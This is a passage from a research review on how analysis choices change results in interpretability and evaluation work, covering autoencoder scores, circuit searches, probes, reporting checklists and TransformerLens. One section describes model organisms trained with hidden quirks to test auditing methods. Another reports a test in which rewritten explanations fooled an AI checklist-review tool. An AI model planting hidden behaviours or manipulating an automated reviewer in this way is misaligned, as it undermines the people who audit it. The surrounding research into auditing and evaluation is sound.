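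They also compared the effect of the pipeline choices with the effect of autoencoder design, which the scores are supposed to reveal. For every kind of score and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the design. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 50%.

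This comparison is less decisive than the percentages make it look. It compares several sources of variation with just one, and it includes only three designs, whose features cannot be matched one to one. The statistical model also assumes that each draw affects all features equally, but average scores stayed fairly stable while the scores of individual features changed a lot. The intraclass correlations are better evidence. They show that the scores of individual features are unreliable, but they do not show that the designs are equally good.

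Another common way to evaluate a feature is to switch it off and measure how much the model's predictions change. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, examined a choice that researchers rarely mention in their papers, the token at which they measure this change. A feature is often active at a hundred or more tokens, and by convention researchers measure at the one where it is most active. But the autoencoder computes this activity, so two autoencoders can select different tokens for what is otherwise the same feature.

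To isolate this effect, Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights and changed one training choice in each. Any two of them picked the same token for only 13.9% of features on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. In a conventional comparison, 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance, respectively, appeared to come from differences between autoencoders in how much a feature matters. When Noël measured all six at a common token, those shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the common token gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the size of the reduction on Gemma-3-1B depends on the rule.

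The test covers only features that were active in all six autoencoders at a common token, 55% of them on one model and 35% on the other. The mismatch in tokens also occurs in autoencoders that other people trained. Among six that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, pairs agreed on the token for 30% to 48% of matched features. Using a common token makes the autoencoders agree, but the measured effect still depends heavily on which token is chosen. Token position accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the effect, more than the features, the autoencoders and their interaction combined.

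Standardising one choice was much less effective for circuits. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind a simple grammatical task, which is to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The grid had seven search objectives (the quantities that rank the connections), seven ways of removing a component and four ways of corrupting the prompts. Two of the removal methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of removal and corruption. With two prompt variants and five seeds, there were 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Four metrics for judging a circuit and three thresholds for accepting one brought the total to 18,480 configurations.

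One of the seven objectives failed in all 220 of its searches because the library's own code crashed when computing a squared error against whole-number targets. Mahale left the bug in place because the library was part of what the study was testing. Of the remaining 15,840 configurations, 8,279 found no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a conclusion.

The configurations produced nine different conclusions, and the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached by 41% of the configurations, was that the behaviour comes from a large circuit concentrated in the early layers. The second most common, at 28%, was that it comes from a small circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Holding the metric constant lowered the flip rate more than holding any other single choice constant, but only to 59.4%.

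When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the conclusion, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. These pairs still disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most. Randomly generated circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the searches found some real structure. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so.

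### Why circuit size and the conclusion depend on different choices

Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) to the combination of removal method and corruption method, and 0.7% to the metric. But fixing the metric lowered the flip rate by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for fixing the removal method and 2.2 for fixing the corruption method.

Both results are possible because a conclusion includes a circuit's size only as one of three classes, along with a group of layers. A choice can therefore double a circuit's size without changing the conclusion, as all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same one. A choice can also change the conclusion when the size stays the same. The 2,492 circuits with exactly 10 connections led to three different conclusions, and the conclusions differed in 45% of pairs of these circuits.

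Mahale does not trace how the metric changes the conclusion, but the definitions of two of the four metrics suggest an answer. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the researcher removes the circuit, and sufficiency measures how much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone. If a model has a backup mechanism, removing a circuit may barely reduce the behaviour even though the circuit can produce all of it. The two metrics would then give higher scores to different parts of the model.

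The metric also affected whether a configuration produced a circuit. Under comprehensiveness, 0.3% of configurations failed to produce one, compared with 77.9% under sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the conclusions instead of the intended 25%. If fewer configurations had failed under the other metrics, the mix of conclusions might have been quite different.

The comparison also understates the influence of the other choices, because its figures for removal and corruption come from fixing only one of them at a time, and circuit size depends on the two together. Fixing both might lower the flip rate much further, since the rate falls to 27.5% among circuits of equal size even when the conclusion still mentions size. Mahale warns that a standards body would achieve almost nothing by standardising the removal method. That is true of standardising the removal method alone,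 but the figures don't show what would happen if the body standardised the corruption method too.

### When the training of the test model varies

To test whether an interpretability method works, researchers need to know in advance what it should find. They often use a model organism, which is a model they have trained to have a particular quirk. Quite different kinds of training can produce the same quirk, but papers tend to describe the quirk as the thing under test.

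Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 model organisms from two base models of about 1 billion parameters. They trained in three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including training on example conversations, on documents that mention the quirk, and on pairs of better and worse answers. A quirk that shows up more often is presumably easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. Every version was within six percentage points of a reference version, except for one base model's document-trained cake versions, which showed the quirk slightly less often.

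The training method still made a large difference to how well four interpretability methods found the quirk. Which training method made a quirk easiest to find was hard to predict, because it changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. The most consistent pattern was that quirks were harder to find when the team had built them into the base model's original training instead of adding them afterwards.

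The team also trained 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. They audited these mainly with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms. An auditing method could therefore look reasonably good or rather poor depending on where its test models came from, and two papers could run the same oracle with identical settings and reach opposite conclusions about it.

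Mixing unrelated data into the training had no consistent effect, although earlier work by Julian Minder and colleagues had found that it makes quirks harder to detect. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, the oracles' accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and changed little in four. Changing the order of the training data also made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between training methods are not just due to chance. However, the team tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to detect under most conditions, so the scores had little room to vary. The quirks are also harmless and the models very small, so it is unclear whether a tendency to deceive in a larger model would depend on the training method in the same way.

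### Whether researchers manufacture the variation

All these experiments are open to the objection that researchers who look for variation can create as much as they like, since anyone who writes enough prompts will eventually find two that give different results. Noël replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall inside the range from the 36 prompt pairs. Each group chose its wording independently and in good faith, so on this view the experiment reproduces the variation in the field without exaggerating it.

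The reply is weaker than it looks because the range it cites, −0.99 to +0.94, covers 96% of the possible values of a correlation. Almost any published value would have fallen inside it. The range also comes from four Qwen2.5 models, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis and Manek used 11 models from three families. Noël concedes that the two published slopes were never directly comparable. The sign of one slope is also uncertain because it depends on which data layout was intended, and two of the released files store layers and texts the other way round from the rest.

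The 36 pairs therefore show that wording can produce either sign, but not that wording caused this disagreement. The finding of Chaudhary and colleagues also held after the one correction Noël could apply. Taking the best of many layers inflates any score, and subtracting this inflation lowered the correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

A better test of the objection is to ask where the versions in each experiment came from.

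| Experiment | Origin of the versions |
|---|---|
| Noël, probes | Written for the experiment; the 12 pipelines all fit one published description |
| Li and colleagues, benchmarks | Settings from benchmark papers, evaluation software and related research, chosen before the results were known |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, feature scores | Public text collections, two widely used models, and random draws |
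| Mahale, circuits | Settings from published implementations, under a plan registered in advance |
| Noël, token position | Six training choices made for the experiment, with a check on autoencoders released by Google |
| Szablewski and colleagues, model organisms | Training methods already in use, plus one new method |

The objection is weakest for the random draws, which were among the most damaging changes that van der Ben and colleagues made. No researcher has a reason to prefer one draw of ten texts over another, so nobody can accuse the team of inventing an eccentric version. The objection is also weak for the line endings that reversed a correlation in the probe experiment, because nobody had chosen them.

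Li and colleagues tested the objection by dropping the two settings they considered less standard, a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and the temperature of 0.7. The largest share of reversed verdicts fell from 48% to 41% on TruthfulQA and from 44% to 41% on BBQ, but rose from 35% to 44% on ToxiGen and from 29% to 33% on XSTest. The reversals disappeared only on CrowS-Pairs. Unusual settings therefore do not explain most of the result.

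Every setting in Mahale's circuit experiment comes from a published implementation, but the grid crosses all of them, and some of the combinations may never have appeared in any paper. More than half of the configurations failed to produce a circuit, which suggests that researchers would not have kept many of them, since someone who found no circuit would probably change the settings and try again.

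The objection holds for the size of the effects. Adding more extreme versions to a grid generally raises the variance, and removing them lowers it, so the 27.5% and 73.2% figures depend on which versions the researchers chose to include. Noël makes the same point about the 36 prompt pairs. The objection is much weaker against the finding that a result can reverse, because two reasonable versions are enough to show it. The three prompt pairs in the first table are very ordinary prompts of their kind.

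### How often published papers differ

None of these experiments measures how often two real papers disagree, because a grid normally counts every version equally, while researchers use some versions more often than others. Suppose a method has two versions that lead to opposite conclusions. In a large grid with equal numbers of each, two randomly chosen configurations disagree half the time. If 95% of published papers use the same version, two randomly chosen papers disagree only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The 73.2% flip rate in the circuit experiment could also be far too high for papers that mostly follow a library's defaults.

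It could also be too low, because every grid leaves choices out. The library that Mahale used lacks at least one published way of removing components. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scoring model and the layer fixed, and Li and colleagues ran all 612 cells of their grid through their own evaluation code. A bug in shared code can affect every configuration at once without showing up as variation. Li and colleagues had to rerun their whole grid after an audit found eight problems in the code, the most important being that it cut prompts short.

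A grid also doesn't show which version is right. Some of the variation may come from worse versions, which researchers should stop using. Token position seems to be an example. Measuring two autoencoders at different tokens makes the comparison faulty, and using the same token for both removes most or all of the apparent disagreement. The wording of a probe's prompts has no such fix, because nobody has a rule for choosing among reasonable descriptions of a test.

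Estimating how often published papers differ would require weighting each configuration by the number of papers that used it, but papers often don't specify their configuration. Noël looked at five papers that switch off single autoencoder features. Only one specified where it measured the effect, which was at a single hand-picked token. The other four did not specify a token position in the sections Noël reviewed.

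## Reporting checklists and configuration records

Authors could settle many of these questions by publishing their settings, which conferences have tried to encourage with reporting checklists. A checklist names what a paper should state, and authors usually answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. A configuration record gives the values themselves in a fixed format, such as "layer: 15". Two research teams can both truthfully answer "yes" to a question about hyperparameters and still have used different ones, so a reader who wants to compare papers field by field needs the values.

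### What general checklists ask for

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required a checklist with every submission in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors filled it in on submission and again with the final version. The items covered the model, the data splits, the hyperparameter ranges, the metrics and the error bars. Of the authors, 97% said that they described their model clearly, and 87% said that they defined their metrics. But 36% answered that error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject.

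A similar checklist followed in natural-language processing (NLP). Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist had 19 items, most of which appeared at all four conferences, including the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of settings tried, the steps for preparing the data, and an explanation of the metrics with links to code. Authors had to answer the questions to submit, but they did not have to put any of the information in the paper.

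The current NeurIPS checklist works in much the same way. Authors attach it to the paper and briefly justify each answer. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist, but a "No" is not by itself grounds for rejection. This lets authors withhold material for good reason, such as when data is private, but it also lets a paper comply fully without disclosing its configuration.

*REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, is a more detailed checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. It covers an identifier for the exact version of the code, the versions of all software packages, and a script that reproduces every result. Authors give the page or section where each item appears, or explain why they left it out. A page or section reference is more useful to readers than a "yes" because it shows them where to find the information.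 Kapoor and colleagues do not insist on every item, and they concede that a complete reproduction script is a demanding standard.

These checklists were written mainly for research that trains models, so they are poorly suited to much alignment research. A researcher using a difference-of-means probe could truthfully answer "not applicable" to every hyperparameter question and never report the layer or the token pooling. In the NLP data, 22% of submissions answered "not applicable" to all the hyperparameter questions. Some authors commented that they had trained no models, and others that they had taken their settings from earlier work.

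Checklist answers can also be ambiguous. Some authors who planned to release their code after acceptance answered "yes" to the question about code, while others answered "no" or "not applicable". A count of "yes" answers therefore includes both papers whose code reviewers could open and papers whose code had only been promised.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

Conferences more often accepted papers whose checklists had more "yes" answers. Magnusson and colleagues grouped the submissions by their number of "yes" answers and compared the groups' acceptance rates. With all four conferences pooled, the number of "yes" answers accounted for 53% of the variation in those rates. Averaging over groups hides most of the variation among individual papers, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for any one paper. Across all items, a "yes" was associated with an acceptance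 rate only 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate of 39.4%.

The pattern also doesn't show that filling in the checklist improves a paper. Authors who are more careful or have more time may both report more and do better research. Papers with "yes" for every checklist item had acceptance rates between 3.3 and 9.9 points below average, depending on the conference, whereas they should have had the highest rates if reviewers had rewarded the answers themselves. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box to get through the form, and conclude that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklists.

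A comparison over time comes closer to measuring the NLP checklist's effect. Before the checklist existed, Jesse Dodge and colleagues read 50 papers from a 2018 conference and recorded which items each one reported. Magnusson and colleagues compared those figures with the checklist answers for papers accepted in 2020 and 2021, and found that eight of the ten items covered by both had become more common.

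Some of that increase could have arisen because independent readers produced the earlier figures, while the later ones come from authors describing their own papers. With a sample of only 50 papers, an item reported by half of them has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction. Another bias understates the increase, because the 2018 sample contained only papers with experiments, to which more of the items apply. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the checklist's effect from a general trend towards fuller reporting.

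It is also hard to tell whether the NeurIPS checklist led more papers to release code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but the conference introduced the checklist in the same year as a policy that expected code from papers with new algorithms. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the reproducibility programme improved the papers. They cite stronger evidence from medicine, where a review found that CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, made reports more complete.

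If the NLP checklist did raise reporting, most of the rise probably came at the start, since repeating the same questions does not seem to have produced further gains. Apart from differences caused by changes to the form, no item's answers varied by more than 6.6 points among the four conferences, held within about a year.

Reviewers had mixed opinions of the checklists. At NeurIPS, 34% said the answers had helped them evaluate a submission. At two of the NLP conferences, 17% found the checklist very useful, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful. The two surveys offered different answer options, so their results can't be compared directly. Reviewers at those two NLP conferences also rated how reproducible each paper seemed. Papers that claimed to link to code scored 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale than papers that did not, the largest gap for any checklist item. Nobody reran the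 experiments to check whether the papers were as reproducible as reviewers thought.

### Checklists for particular methods

Two of the 2026 preprints that measured the effect of configuration choices also proposed ways to report those choices. The proposals are more specific than the general checklists, and under both, researchers would report some evidence of stability along with the settings.

The five-field checklist by van der Ben and colleagues covers scores of sparse-autoencoder features. Authors should report the name, size and subject matter of the text collection; the number of example texts and the rule for picking them; and the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions. Authors who used only one random draw should acknowledge this as a limitation, and the stability statistic requires at least one repeated run.

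Each field corresponds to something the team's experiments covered, which explains some of the gaps. There is no field for the scoring model or the layer, which the team kept fixed, even though its own review of earlier research lists both, along with prompt wording, among the known influences on scores. There is also no field for the rule for excluding features. When the team required exactly ten example texts per feature, the number of usable features on Apertus-8B fell by 51%. Two papers could therefore fill in all five fields identically and still average over quite different sets of features.

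The GRID card by Li and colleagues is for benchmark scores. One card covers one model on one benchmark and has six parts:

- the settings that produced the score: prompt template, randomness of word choice, number of worked examples, scoring rule, numerical precision of the weights, and a hash of the weights (a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes)
- the score itself
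- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of other configurations
- how often the model would switch between passing and failing at a threshold that someone outside the study has set
- how stable its rank is among a declared list of models
- a statement of what the evaluator did not vary

The last part is unusual and valuable because it shows readers the limits of the evidence. The card still depends on its designers knowing which settings matter. Li and colleagues reran their grid mainly because of a bug that shortened long prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing the end, without warning. In prompts with several worked examples, the test question came at the end, so the model never received it. After the team changed the software to cut from the beginning instead, the average running time per configuration rose from about 180 to 430 seconds. The fix changed none of the six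 settings on the card, so cards from before and after it would have listed the same configuration.

The choices Noël had to guess when recomputing published probe scores are a good test of these lists. The table shows the closest item in each list for each of those choices and for the wording of the prompt pair.

| Choice | NLP checklist | REFORMS | Five-field checklist | GRID card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
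| Wording of the prompt pair | description of the method | data sources | none | prompt template |
| Layers that enter the maximum | description of the method | metrics | none | none |
| Tokens dropped before averaging (blank or start-of-text) | pre-processing | data transformations | none | none |
| Shortening of long prompts | pre-processing | data transformations | none | none |
| Line endings | pre-processing | data transformations | none | none |

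The comparison is a little unfair to the two specialised lists, since neither is meant for probes, but it shows a trade-off. The general items cover nearly any choice, provided the author realises there was one to report, and few people would think of an invisible line ending as pre-processing. The specialised items are much harder to overlook, but they cover only choices that someone has already identified as important.

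A checklist for probes could start from the rows of this table and include the full text of both prompts and a hash of the prompt file. Noël's paper states most of these settings and fixes the exact version of every model in a configuration file. This list is probably incomplete, because Noël examined only one family of probes.

Publishing the code should disclose even choices that nobody noticed, but an exact commit may not capture everything. Git can convert line endings when it copies files to another computer, so two people could download the same commit and give the model slightly different prompts. Comparing hashes of the text as the program reads it would reveal this.

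### How much tuning the baseline received

Researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, and the result depends on how much effort they put into tuning each one. A researcher testing a new steering method might try 100 settings (20 layers at five strengths each) and compare the best result with a simple, untuned instruction in the prompt. The steering method could then score higher by chance even if it is no better, because the researcher picked the best of 100 results.

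Jesse Dodge, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report this. Instead of giving only the best score, researchers estimate the best score they would expect after one trial, two trials and so on. A trial means running the method with one setting and measuring its score on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing among settings. If V is the score of a random trial, the expected best of n trials is

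E(best of n) = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over all possible scores v. P(V ≤ v)ⁿ is the chance that all n trials score v or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose a method scores 60, 70 or 80 with equal probability, depending on the setting. One trial gives 70 on average. With three trials, the best is 60 only if all three score 60, which has a probability of 1/27. All three score 70 or less with a probability of 8/27, so the best is exactly 70 with a probability of 7/27. That leaves 19/27 for a best score of 80, and the expected best is

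(1 × 60 + 7 × 70 + 19 × 80) / 27 = 76.7

| Trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 76.7 |
| 10 | 79.8 |

If two identical methods behave like this, and a researcher tries three settings for the new one but only one for the baseline, the new method will appear to gain 6.7 points on average, entirely because of the unequal tuning.

The number of trials can also change which of two different methods scores higher. Suppose a rival method scores 72 with any setting. It beats the method in the table after one trial, 72 to 70, and loses after two, 72 to 74.4. Dodge and colleagues found published cases where researchers would have reached a different conclusion with more or less computation. A claim that one method is better than another is therefore incomplete without the number of trials each received.

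The calculation takes little compute because researchers can apply it to trials they have already run. But it assumes the trials are independent random draws from a fixed range of settings, which is true of automatic random search but not of manual tuning, where a researcher adjusts each setting after seeing the last result. The result also depends on the range, since a badly chosen range contains more poor settings. The expected best validation score also tends to overestimate performance on new data, because the validation data were also used to pick the setting.

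At the 2020 conference in the sample, one item on the NLP checklist asked for the expected validation performance or another statistic that shows how results change with the number of trials. A year later, the same conference asked for any summary statistic, such as a mean or an error bar. The share of "yes" answers differed by 27.3 percentage points between the two years. Magnusson and colleagues analyse both versions under one label, so anyone who compared the two rates without reading the questions would mistake a change of wording for a change of practice.

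Fewer than half of the submissions answered "yes" to this item or to the one on the number of search trials. Even a "yes" would not show whether a comparison was fair, because neither item requires a separate figure for the baseline. REFORMS has an item on whether the baselines are appropriate and another on the range of the hyperparameters and how authors selected them, but it does not explicitly require the number of trials. A more useful record would list, for every method compared, the settings tried, their number and the rule for choosing among them.

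### Records that software can compare

Software can record a configuration more reliably than an author can, since it has access to the values in use, including defaults the author never thought about. A well-known example comes from machine translation, where researchers usually report a BLEU score, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) pointed out that BLEU has several settings that papers often leave out. Scores differed by as much as 1.8 points between common configurations, mostly because researchers split the human translation into words in different ways.

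Suppose, for example, that the human translation is "It's a well-known fact." and the machine produces "It is a well known fact." If the software splits the text only at spaces, the machine translation has six tokens, and only two of them ("a" and "fact.") appear in the human version. If the software also separates punctuation, hyphens and contractions, the same machine translation has seven tokens, and six of them match.

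Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that takes unprocessed text, splits it into tokens by its own rules and prints a signature next to the score. A typical signature is `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`.

| Part of the signature | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | one human translation per sentence |
| case:mixed | capital and small letters count as different |
| eff:no | sequences of every length up to four words count, even in very short texts |
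| tok:13a | the rules for splitting text into words |
| smooth:exp | what to do when no sequence of a given length matches |
| version:2.0.0 | the version of sacreBLEU |

If two papers print the same signature, they calculated BLEU in the same way, but the metric is only one field of the configuration. The signature does not identify the model, the settings it ran with or the test set, and it does not show whether anyone cleaned up the translations before scoring them.

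Probes could have a signature too. An invented example is `pair:9c02|layers:all|pool:mean|drop:start+space|trunc:none|score:maxauroc|version:1.3`, where 9c02 is the beginning of a hash of the prompt pair. If another paper printed the same string except for `pair:51ee` and `layers:middle`, a program could report that five of the seven fields match and name the two that differ. But the hash would not show how much the prompts differ, because a single extra space changes it as completely as a new set of prompts would. Papers therefore need to include the prompt text as well.

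The version field is important because the software can matter more than the settings. Li and colleagues ran one model with the same nominal settings in three popular evaluation packages, and its TruthfulQA scores spanned 21.7 points. The packages scored slightly different things. One, for example, compared the probabilities of the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The entry "likelihood scoring" would have been accurate for both and would not have revealed this difference.

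In summarisation research, missing configuration records have made published scores hard to reproduce and check. The field's standard metric, ROUGE, measures the overlap between a machine's summary and one written by a person. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that they routinely left out the settings needed to reproduce their scores. Many also used unofficial versions of the software with errors that produce wrong scores. Because the papers seldom cited the software they used, Grusky could not reliably tell which scores were correct.

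This seems inconsistent with the checklist answers, in which NLP authors claimed to explain their metrics more often than they claimed to report most other items. The papers Grusky reviewed cover a much longer period, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, an author can explain what ROUGE measures, answer "yes" in good faith and leave out details another researcher would need to get the same number.

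A schema extends the idea of a signature from one metric to a whole evaluation. It specifies which fields a results file must contain and how to write them, so that a program can read files from different groups. Every Eval Ever is a recent example. Readers can compare only the fields a schema includes, and results from older papers will have gaps wherever the authors did not keep the information.

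The files that Li and colleagues promise to release give an idea of how long a complete record would be. They include:

- the exact versions of the models, the datasets and the software libraries
- hashes of the downloaded weights
- every test question and worked example, in order
- the seeds
- the model's raw output for every question

The GRID card reduces all this to six settings and a few statistics that fit on a page. The card is quick to read, but a reader would need the files to find something like the truncated prompts. Li and colleagues commit to releasing the files but do not claim to have released them with the preprint.

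Intermediate results can be almost as useful as settings. Noël could recheck the two earlier studies of evaluation awareness only because the score at every layer, the probe directions and the prompts were public. Most studies of this kind release much less.

### Inaccurate and strategic answers

Authors fill in checklists about their own work, usually close to a deadline, and may want to look thorough. Direct evidence on the accuracy of their answers is scarce, and the best available comes from NeurIPS 2019. About 40% of authors there stated at submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the unconfirmed claims may also have been true, since a reviewer can miss a link. If the same proportion held for the NLP submissions, 45.9% of which claimed to link to code, about 33% of submissions would have a confirmed link.

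The claim that a paper comes with code is also one of the easiest to check. Checking that a paper gives the bounds of every hyperparameter takes much longer, and Pineau and colleagues leave open whether the individual checklist answers are accurate. Reviewers often did not look even at the code. They reported that a paper came with code in 5,298 cases, and looked at it in only 2,255 of them.

Some authors did not engage with the form. In the NLP data, 848 submissions (8.2%) had the same answer to every question. Most of these were all "yes", and another 89 were entirely blank, which only one conference allowed. The item on describing the model was meant to catch careless answers, because the answer should be "yes" for nearly every paper. It can catch authors who tick "no" throughout, but it misses the far more common case of ticking "yes" throughout.

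Automatic checking does not necessarily solve the problem. The NeurIPS Checklist Assistant is an AI tool that compares authors' checklist answers and explanations with the text of the paper, without running any code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an adversarial test in which the testers rewrote the explanations but not the papers, and the tool's assessments became more favourable. The assessments evidently depended on how persuasive the explanations were as well as on what the papers contained. Authors who use such a tool to improve their own drafts have little reason to fool it, but they would have a reason if a conference used its ratings to decide which papers to accept.

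A GRID card can mislead even when every entry is true. Li and colleagues warn that someone making a claim about a model could game the card by choosing which other configurations to include. On TruthfulQA, for example, a company could declare only the likelihood configurations, which all ranked the three models identically, and truthfully report a perfectly stable ranking. An attentive reader would notice this from the card's statement of what the evaluator did not vary. Li and colleagues think that someone other than the claimant should control the card when it is used officially.

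These problems make compliance rates hard to trust, because a "yes" can be careless, generous or based on a different reading of the question. Specific values are easier to check. If a paper says that it averaged over all tokens at layer 15, another researcher can look for that in the code or try it, and may find that the entry is false. Magnusson and colleagues recommend publishing the answers with each paper, together with the sections they refer to, so that readers can check them. They also recommend continuing to audit papers by hand, which would show how far to trust the answers in papers that weren't audited.

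## Shared reference codebases

Two papers that omit the same setting may still have used the same value, because many settings come from software defaults. Interpretability researchers often build on a reference codebase, a library that many studies use to run a method. The best known is TransformerLens, written by Neel Nanda. Teams that use the same release with the same settings share much code that they don't have to describe. But the library has options, and its defaults have changed, so stating that a study used TransformerLens narrows down its configuration but doesn't fully specify it.

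### How TransformerLens works

For its first few years, TransformerLens had a single implementation of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and copied each supported model's weights into it. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, this let researchers run the same analysis on another model just by changing the model's name. The single implementation also made the code hard to read.

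The library attaches a named hook point to each activation, where a researcher can read or replace the value. For example, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream at the start of layer 8. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds its result to. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model and stores all the activations under their names.

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses hook points for activation patching on GPT-2 small, with the same kind of sentence as in Mahale's circuit search. In the clean prompt, Mary gives away a bottle of milk, so the model should name John as the recipient. In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk. The metric is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary", which is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The code copies the clean residual stream into the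 corrupted run at one layer and one token, and then calculates

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A patched difference of 0.769 would give 3.507/7.014, or 0.5, meaning that half of the behaviour had returned.

Hook names also let readers check what an experiment did. In an earlier example in the same notebook, the text describes removing attention head 7 in layer 0, but the code sets head 8 to zero. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens.) Readers need the code to know which head's removal produced the reported result.

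*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that the maintainers had to reimplement every new architecture, and that any difference from the original was "a latent source of bugs". In April 2026, version 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which instead runs the original code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard implementation of most open models. For each architecture, an adapter maps the model's names for its parts onto TransformerLens's names and attaches the hook points. The release covered 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families for version 2.0. The old loader, HookedTransformer, still works but is deprecated, and the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version.

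### What weight processing changes

HookedTransformer also rewrote each model's weights while loading them. The rewriting keeps the model's predictions the same but changes the numbers that researchers study. TransformerBridge leaves the weights alone unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour.

One part of it concerns layer norm, which many models apply to the residual stream before a layer reads it. Layer norm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift b. If x is the vector after the subtraction and division, and the next layer has weights W and a constant c, then the layer computes

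(x * g + b)W + c = x(diag(g)W) + (bW + c)

Here * multiplies entry by entry, and diag(g) is a matrix with g on its diagonal. The right-hand side describes a layer with weights diag(g)W and constant bW + c. The library can store these and discard g and b, a step called folding.

Take x = (1, −1), g = (1, 4), b = (1, 0), W = (2, 1) as a column, and c = 3.

| | Original | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Output of layer norm | (2, −4) | (1, −1) |
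| Weights of the next layer | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Constant | 3 | 5 |
| Result | 4 − 4 + 3 = 3 | 2 − 4 + 5 = 3 |

The result is the same, but a researcher looking for the entry with the largest weight would pick the first entry in the original and the second in the folded version.

Centring the writing weights changes the residual stream, unlike folding. The library adjusts the weights so that everything the layers add to the stream has a mean of zero. The model's output stays the same because layer norm would have subtracted the mean anyway. The output can change if any layer reads the stream without subtracting the mean, and the maintainers have switched centring off for at least one such model.

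The library also centres the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the stream into logits. This subtracts the same number from every logit, so logits of 5, 2 and 2 become 2, −1 and −1. Probabilities and logit differences don't change, but the logit of a single answer does. This setting could therefore make two patching studies disagree if they measure the correct answer's logit, but not if they measure logit differences.

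TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component raises an answer's logit. It calls the attributions from raw weights "wrong". They are wrong if the researcher multiplies a component's contribution by the raw unembedding, because that leaves out the scale g of the final layer norm. A researcher who applies g separately can get a sound attribution from raw weights.

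### Two studies of layer 8

Suppose two teams train a difference-of-means probe on "the residual stream at layer 8" of GPT-2 small, and both cite TransformerLens. Team A uses HookedTransformer and reads `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the input to layer 8. Team B uses TransformerBridge and reads `blocks.8.hook_out`, the output of the same layer. The library counts layers from zero, so A's vectors have passed through eight layers and B's through nine. The demo notebook includes a warning about this kind of shift. The heads behind its patching results are in layers 7 and 8, but the results seem to point to layers 8 and 9 because the code patches the stream at the start of each layer.

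Even if both teams read the start of the layer, A's vectors are centred and B's are not. The numbers below are invented.

| | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| First text | (3, 5, 1, 7) | (−1, 1, −3, 3) |
| Second text | (7, 1, 5, 3) | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
| Length of each vector | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | −0.60 |

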